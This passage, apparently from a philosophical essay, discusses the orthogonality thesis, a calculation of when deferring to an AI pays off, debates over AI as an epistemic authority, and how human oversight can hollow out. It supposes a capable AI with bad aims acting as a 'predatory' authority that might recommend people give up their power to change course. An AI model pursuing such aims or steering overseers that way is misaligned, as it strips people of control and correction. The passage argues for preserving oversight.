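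The argument overlooks the possibility that a superintelligence could discover what is right and not care. Yudkowsky came to see that he had treated "right" as if it meant an argument that would move every possible mind. A chess program given the information that its opponent would be heartbroken to lose would still play to win, because nothing in it gives that fact any weight. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he treated friendliness to people as something designers have to build in.

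Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reject it because they think moral truths give every rational being a reason to act, so a mind that understood them well enough would be moved by them. If they are right, a Power would be good, but people would have to be very confident in this disputed ethical theory before relying on it. Human experience doesn't offer much reassurance, since clever people have committed many of the worst crimes.

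Superior ability can't make up for doubtful aims, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose people choose well in 70% of important decisions. An AI with good aims would choose well in 95%, and an AI with bad aims would make a choice that is good for people in only 20%. If q is the probability that the AI's aims are good, deferring to it is better when 0.95q + 0.2(1 − q) is more than 0.7, which requires q above about 67%. If the AI were perfect at getting what it wants, the AI's figures would become 100% and 0%, and the required q would rise to 70%. In this example, the more capable AI needs slightly more trust because it would be better at pursuing bad aims as well as good ones.

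### AI as an epistemic authority

Philosophers have recently begun to ask whether an AI can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose judgement on a subject people ought to accept over their own. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that doctors will be obliged to rely on a medical AI if it reliably outperforms them. They see a problem with this, because a doctor who can't explain the system's advice can't help patients weigh it against what they care about.

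In *Experts or Authorities?*, Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine (2024) deny that an accurate AI is an authority. On their account, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, though a person who uses an AI well can be part of a larger whole that has expertise. Rico Hauswald (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* that an AI can fill the role of an authority even if it has no beliefs or intentions to communicate.

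For someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, reliability matters more than whether the system truly understands medicine. People rightly trust a thermometer over their own sense of whether they have a fever, even though it understands nothing. But understanding still matters, because an expert who knows why a method works can often tell when it is about to fail, while a user who has only a record of past success can't. If an AI can correctly explain its results and predict its own failures, it is also harder to argue that it lacks understanding in any sense that matters to the user.

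Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. If a doctor is right more often than a patient, a patient who sometimes overrules the doctor on a hunch will usually do worse than one who always defers. Jennifer Lackey objects that a person who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when a trusted authority says something monstrous. She worries about predatory experts, who exploit the trust they have earned through their expertise.

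Lackey's objection is especially serious for AI, because the people who defer would include its overseers. They could still rely on some of their own reasons by refusing advice that crosses certain lines, such as advice to harm people or to remove their own ability to change course. An AI that really did know better would sometimes be right to recommend crossing one of those lines, and refusing would then be a mistake. People might reasonably accept such mistakes, since they can't tell a correct recommendation of this kind from a predatory one.

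The same reasoning suggests handing over decisions piecemeal. People can let an AI decide matters in which it has a long record under similar conditions, the results appear quickly and a bad decision can be undone, such as routing traffic or scheduling repairs. They have much less reason to let it decide what to aim for, or make any decision that would prevent them from taking back the power to decide.

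Giving a person the final say on decisions that aren't handed over does not guarantee control. Someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations a day, each based on more analysis than they could read in a year, will approve nearly all of them. To have a real choice, people would have to slow the work enough that they can refuse recommendations, and accept that a rival who defers completely to the AI may get more done.
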